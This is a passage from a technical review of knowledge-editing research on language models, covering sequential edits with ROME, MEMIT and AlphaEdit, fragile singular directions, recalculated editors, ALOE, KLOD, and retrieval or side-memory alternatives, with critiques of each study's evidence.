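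Luo and colleagues tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using between 1 and 10,000 examples. They arranged facts in a hierarchy, from broad questions, such as what the DNA double helix is, to details, such as when scientists discovered it. AlphaEdit tended to change too much and ReLearn too little. In open-ended answers, editing caused unwanted spread in 35% of cases and contradictions in 30%, compared with 15% and 12% for unlearning. Unlearning left the old knowledge in place in 35% of cases, compared with 20% for editing. In their introduction, the researchers report that editing spreads too far for the broad questions, but in their results they report this for the details.

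As the number of examples grew, accuracy on direct questions rose at first and then levelled off or fell, while the model still answered reversed questions according to the old fact. Luo and colleagues call this a consistency collapse. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that more AlphaEdit edits per claim didn't help.

The accuracy figures limit what these comparisons can show. Every question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. With ten examples on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 25%, which is weak evidence that the edit worked. ReLearn and ordinary LoRA training both scored 16.7%, and LoRA fell to 12.5% with 1,000 examples. These lower scores could mean that the models still chose the old answers.

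Luo and colleagues conclude that LoRA is unreliable for continual updates, which seems to conflict with SDF's success with LoRA. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues trained on examples from question templates, while SDF uses thousands of varied documents that connect a claim to its causes and consequences. The models and tests also differed, so a direct comparison would require training the same model with LoRA on equal amounts of each kind of text and asking it the same questions.

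## Many edits, and keeping facts outside the weights

A model that stays in use for years will need thousands of corrections, and most of them will arrive one at a time. Editing methods that handle a single fact well often fail over a long series of edits, because they calculate each edit for the model as it is at that moment, and later edits change the model.

Suppose ROME has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by giving the tower's key a new value. A later edit to a lower layer can slightly change the key that the tower's name produces, and an edit to a higher layer may stop the new value from leading to "Rome". Edits to the same matrix also change the tower's value when their keys overlap with the tower's. A change 1% as large as the original correction would hardly show in a test of one edit. After 10,000 edits, such changes would typically add up to a shift as large as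 the original correction if their directions were random, and a hundred times as large if they were all in the same direction.

### What happens after many edits

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let edited models generate answers freely and had another language model grade them. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on every measure as edits accumulated, while AlphaEdit held up better. After all the zsRE edits, the AlphaEdit-edited model answered 69.5% of direct questions and 55.5% of rephrased ones correctly, but only 8.6% of questions about consequences of the edited facts.

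The table gives results after a series of zsRE edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. GRACE keeps its changes in a side memory. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) keeps new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt.

| Method | Direct question | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
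| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scored 15.5 on unrelated facts, so AlphaEdit lost about half of that score. ROME scored 36 on direct questions after a single edit, so most of its failure came from the accumulation of edits. Some edited models produced the right next word but then reasoned their way back to the outdated fact or invented an explanation for the new one.

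Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities, but their results for AlphaEdit are an exception. ROME lowered the reasoning model's average accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.74 points after 10 edits and eliminated nearly all of it after 100, while AlphaEdit caused almost no loss. However, a hundred edits may be too few to reveal the damage. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, and the model's average on five general tests fell from 62.1 to 25.5. The edited Qwen2.5-7B also stopped giving any of the new answers.

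### Fragile directions

Ren and colleagues also propose a reason for the damage. They ran 100,000 text samples through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the vector that each layer's MLP block outputs. These vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A singular value decomposition finds a set of such directions, all at right angles, and gives each one a singular value $\sigma_k$. With $n$ samples, the typical size of the output along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes the output by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

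$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A value above 1 means the change is larger than the output's usual size in that direction. The table shows four of the measured layers. The effective rank estimates how many of the 4,096 directions carry a substantial share of the variation.

| Layer | Effective rank | Largest $\sigma$ | Smallest $\sigma$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,249 | 194.1 | 0.0000034 | 57 million |
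| 15 | 3,177 | 504.9 | 0.00012 | 4.2 million |
| 30 | 2,066 | 4,922.3 | 0.000039 | 128 million |
| 31 | 1,023 | 13,003.3 | 0.00305 | 4.3 million |

Suppose an edit changes the output of layer 15 by 0.01 in every direction. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so $R$ is $3.16/504.9$, or about 0.006, in the largest direction and $3.16/0.00012$, or about 26,000, in the smallest. If successive edits change the output in the same direction, $R$ also grows in proportion to the number of edits.

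Ren and colleagues don't assume that the small directions mean anything, or that edits concentrate there. Changes in a direction in which the output has hardly ever varied might not affect later layers, and then even a 26,000-fold change would be harmless. Some of the smallest values may not describe the model at all, because in layers 5 and 30 they are less than a fifty-millionth of the largest, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

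The measure also poorly distinguishes editors that fail from editors that last. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ was above 1 in at least 4,093 of the 4,096 directions in layers 5 to 30. For MEND, which collapses quickly, it was above 1 in at most 14 directions in any layer measured.

Another reason to doubt these figures is that the average size of the change at layers 10 to 30 was identical to two decimals for all three editors, for example 9.00 at layer 30. Three different editors would be unlikely to match so closely. One layer later, the averages were 0.05 for AlphaEdit, 0.03 for MEMIT and 0.53 for ROME. The comparison may have paired outputs from different prompts at some layers. With bell-shaped data, that mistake would give an average $R_k$ of about 1.13 for any editor. AlphaEdit's average at layer 15, excluding the largest value, was about 1.10. This evidence is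 circumstantial, but it makes the one-edit results weak support for the theory.

Over longer runs, larger $R_k$ correlated strongly with lower scores on direct questions for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but only weakly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). If an editor keeps getting worse, anything that grows with the number of edits will correlate with its falling scores, so these correlations don't show that the fragile directions cause the decline.

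The directions with the largest singular values may be more informative. Ren and colleagues measured how well the top ten at layer 30 lined up with those of the unedited model, where 1 means no change. With ROME, the alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.97 after 1,000. This matches the order in which the two editors fail, although the theory is about the weakest directions. Ren and colleagues call their framework a hypothesis that further work could refute.

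### Keeping account of earlier edits

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from how editors combine one edit with the next. They start from the observation that MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts at once but fails when it inserts them one by one. If the damage came from editing weights as such, every editor of this kind should eventually collapse.

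Their method keeps the original matrix $W_0$ and two running sums. For each edit $i$, it needs the key $k_i$ and the gap $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ between the wanted value and the original one. After $j$ edits,

$$A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^{\top} + \lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad W_j = W_0 + B_jA_j^{-1}$$

Here $K_0$ holds the keys of facts to preserve, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the new and old facts count. The order of the edits doesn't affect the sums, so $W_j$ is the same matrix we would get by inserting all $j$ facts at once.

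Their simplest example uses a single number instead of a matrix. Every edit has a key of 1 and a target change of 1, and one old fact with a key of 1 pulls the change toward 0. An editor that doesn't account for earlier edits adds $1/2$ each time. One that protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, adds $1/(t+1)$ at edit $t$. The new method gives a total change of $t/(t+1)$ after $t$ edits.

| Edits | Ignores earlier edits | Protects earlier keys | Recalculates from the original |
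|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 500.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues prove the same pattern for the largest possible size of the weights. It grows in proportion to the number of edits for the first kind of editor and with the logarithm of that number for the second, but stays below a constant for the third. The first two columns show worst cases, in which the editor attempts the full change every time. If an editor measured the gap to the same target from the current weights, half of that gap would already be closed after the first edit. If it also protected earlier keys, its update would be the same as the new method's. The new method's advantage therefore depends on how other editors calculate the gap.

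In the experiments, editors that did not account for earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits, and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000. The MEMIT version of the new method kept working on Qwen3-8B for 10,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, success on direct questions fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, success on rephrased questions from 54.4% to 49.0%, and accuracy on MMLU from 72.5% to 70.5%.

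The mathematical guarantee assumes that keys and gaps stay below fixed limits. Liu and colleagues note that both can grow with the weights, so the guarantee may not hold once a model begins to collapse. In layer 4 of Qwen3-8B, the size of the matrix rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits and had not levelled off.

The fastest version took about 9 hours for 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, compared with 15 to 18 hours for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a related editor. But it updates its matrices step by step, so rounding errors build up. On Qwen3-8B, it ended with 81.2% success, compared with 91.3% for the version that recalculates everything from $W_0$.

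The guarantee also requires every key and gap to stay fixed, so the main tests edited each layer independently. MEMIT normally lets a change in one layer affect the calculation for the next. When Liu and colleagues allowed this, the results no longer matched inserting all the facts together. Computing each new value with the current edited model raised success on zsRE to 98.3%, compared with 91.3% for inserting everything at once. This fits the idea that edits fail partly because their values were computed for an earlier version of the model.

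Someone who had kept the tower's key and gap should be able to undo that edit alone by subtracting its terms from the sums $A$ and $B$ and recalculating the weights. According to the formula, this should give the weights that the other edits alone would have produced, but it would still need testing. Without the subtraction, a second edit that moved the tower from Rome to Berlin would leave both targets in the sums, and the matrix would produce a value between them.

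The reported tests cover direct and rephrased questions, unrelated facts, and general abilities such as judging sentiment or grammar. They don't cover the consequences of an edited fact, where AlphaEdit did worst in Ren and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that current edits often change a model's answer without enabling it to reason from the new answer.

### Deciding where an edit applies

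Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, try to stop interference by giving each edit an address, a vector that determines which hidden states the edit affects. They leave an MLP matrix $W$ as it is and add a second term to its output:

$$F(h) = Wh + U\,g(h), \qquad g(h) = \phi\big(\alpha \odot (V^{\top}\bar h - \tau)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the matrix, and $\bar h$ is the same vector scaled to length one. Each column of $V$ is an edit's address, and the matching column of $U$ is the change the edit makes. The function $\phi$ turns each match score into a gate between 0 and 1, and sets any gate below 0.001 to exactly 0. For example, if an edit has a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5 and a sharpness $\alpha$ of 10, a prompt that matches its address with a score of 0.9 gets a gate of 0.98. The gate is 0 for a prompt with a score of −0.3, so the edit has no effect on it.

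For each edit, ALOE needs three kinds of prompts to learn the addresses: paraphrases, unrelated questions, and questions about other facts with the same subject. The last kind helps avoid a weakness of ROME, which uses almost the same key for the tower's location and its architect.

Li and colleagues tested ALOE with sets of 839 to 1,301 edits on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Its efficacy was between 0.955 and 0.999 and its locality between 0.981 and 1.000, while AlphaEdit's locality on Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.33 to 0.58. But ALOE gave the new answer to only 22–47% of rephrased questions. In one test, its gate averaged 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for paraphrases. Much of ALOE's high locality therefore comes from edits that rarely apply, even when they should.

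ALOE's results also don't show that it can handle a sequence of edits, because it fits all the edits together and the evaluation doesn't test adding another one afterwards. The evaluation doesn't cover the edits' consequences or the model's general abilities either. Storage and computation grow with every edit. Each edit has its own columns, so deleting them might be a simple way to withdraw it, but because ALOE fits the columns jointly, a tester would have to check that the remaining edits still worked.

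KLOD, Jeong and colleagues' method, is a form of finetuning that limits how much each edit changes the model's predictions. Ordinary training keeps making "Rome" more likely and doesn't control which other words lose probability. KLOD stops once "Rome" reaches a chosen probability, 85% in the main tests, and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all the other words. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions within the prompt.

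After 3,000 CounterFact edits with KLOD, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 99.7% of direct questions but kept only 44.8% of its original predictions on unrelated prompts. With the closest competing finetuning method, it kept 1.9%. Jeong and colleagues call the setting sequential, but they train on all 3,000 edits together over several passes, so the result is weak evidence of how well KLOD handles corrections that arrive over months.

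### Keeping new facts outside the weights

A developer can avoid most of this interference by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing new facts elsewhere. Retrieval stores them as ordinary text. A search program looks through a collection of text for passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. To change the tower's location to Rome, the developer adds a sentence with the new location to the collection.

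Side-memory editors store changes in a form made for the model. SERAC, from 2022, keeps a list of edits and trains a classifier to detect whether a question falls within the scope of one. If it does, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE, from 2023, stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and a value. When a hidden state is close enough to a key, GRACE replaces the hidden state with the matching value, and the later layers continue from there.

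Liu and colleagues compared the AlphaEdit version of their own method with several methods that keep facts outside the weights, after 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B. Of these, IKE puts example edits in the prompt, and WISE trains a side module and uses it selectively.

| Method | Direct question | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts | Time per answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 1.28 |
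| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 0.55 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| AlphaEdit, recalculated from the original | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 0.32 |

GRACE responds almost only to the original wording. SERAC never gave the new answer on any of the three models tested, perhaps because its classifier sent every question to the original model. That could be a fault in the setup, so it is weak evidence against the design. The weight editor handled rephrased questions best, whereas retrieval had a large lead in the tests by Ren and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those tests used SCR, different data and a different grading method, and didn't include the recalculated editor. A fair comparison would run SCR and the recalculated editor on the same edits and include questions about the edits' consequences.

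#### Training with a separate store

Retrieval and side memories are added to a model that has already learned where the tower is. A developer could instead train a model from the start to look facts up in a store of records, and keep those facts out of the weights. This would come closest to a database, because the record for the tower's location would have an address, and overwriting "Paris" there would change what the model finds.

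The hard part would be keeping the fact out of the weights. Removing every sentence of the form "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" from the training text wouldn't be enough, because other sentences, such as a description of the tower's view over the Seine, would also reveal its location. To check, a tester could empty the record and ask the model where the tower is. If the model still answered "Paris", it would have another copy of the fact, and changing the record might not change everything the model does with it.

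The table compares what each design would allow.

| Design | Reading a new fact | Changing it | Deleting it | What the weights still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Read the text | Rewrite the text | Remove the text | Everything from training, including "Paris" |
| SERAC | Read the stored edit | Replace the edit | Remove the edit | The original model's facts, and whatever the second model learned |
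| GRACE | Find the entry, which contains vectors | Compute a new value | Remove the entry | Everything from training, including "Paris" |
| Separate fact store | Look up the record | Overwrite the record | Remove the record | Any fact that training failed to keep out |

With retrieval, SERAC and GRACE, deleting the entry for Rome brings back the answer "Paris". This undoes the edit cleanly, which weight editors struggle to do, but it can't remove the original fact from the model. With a separate store, shown in the last row, deleting the record should leave the model without an answer.

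### Whether retrieval makes editing unnecessary

There is a strong case for using retrieval to keep a model up to date. A correction takes one sentence, anyone can read it, and thousands of corrections don't damage the weights. SCR also did far better than the weight editors on questions about the consequences of a changed fact, which agrees with the earlier result that models could infer more from a fact in the prompt than from a ROME edit. Still, SCR answered fewer than half of those questions correctly.

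Retrieval makes each answer slower, because the search takes time and the prompt becomes longer. It also has to find the right text, which is hard when a question about the sights of Paris doesn't mention the tower. Even when the text is in the prompt, a model may not follow it. Ren and colleagues present SCR as a reference point and don't reject weight editing altogether, since weight editing adds no delay and might still work under careful limits.

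Retrieval makes internal editing unnecessary only if the aim is to control answers in a system that always runs with the store attached. It doesn't remove a private address or dangerous instructions from the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the store and access them again. Weight editing isn't yet a dependable way to remove them either, because masks could recover many of the original answers after ROME and MEMIT edits.

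Retrieval also can't help a user find out what a model learned in training. If someone had trained a false story about the tower into the weights, it would still be there even if every document in the store were accurate, and it could influence the answer whenever the search returned nothing relevant. To look for it, an investigator would have to disconnect the store and examine the model itself.
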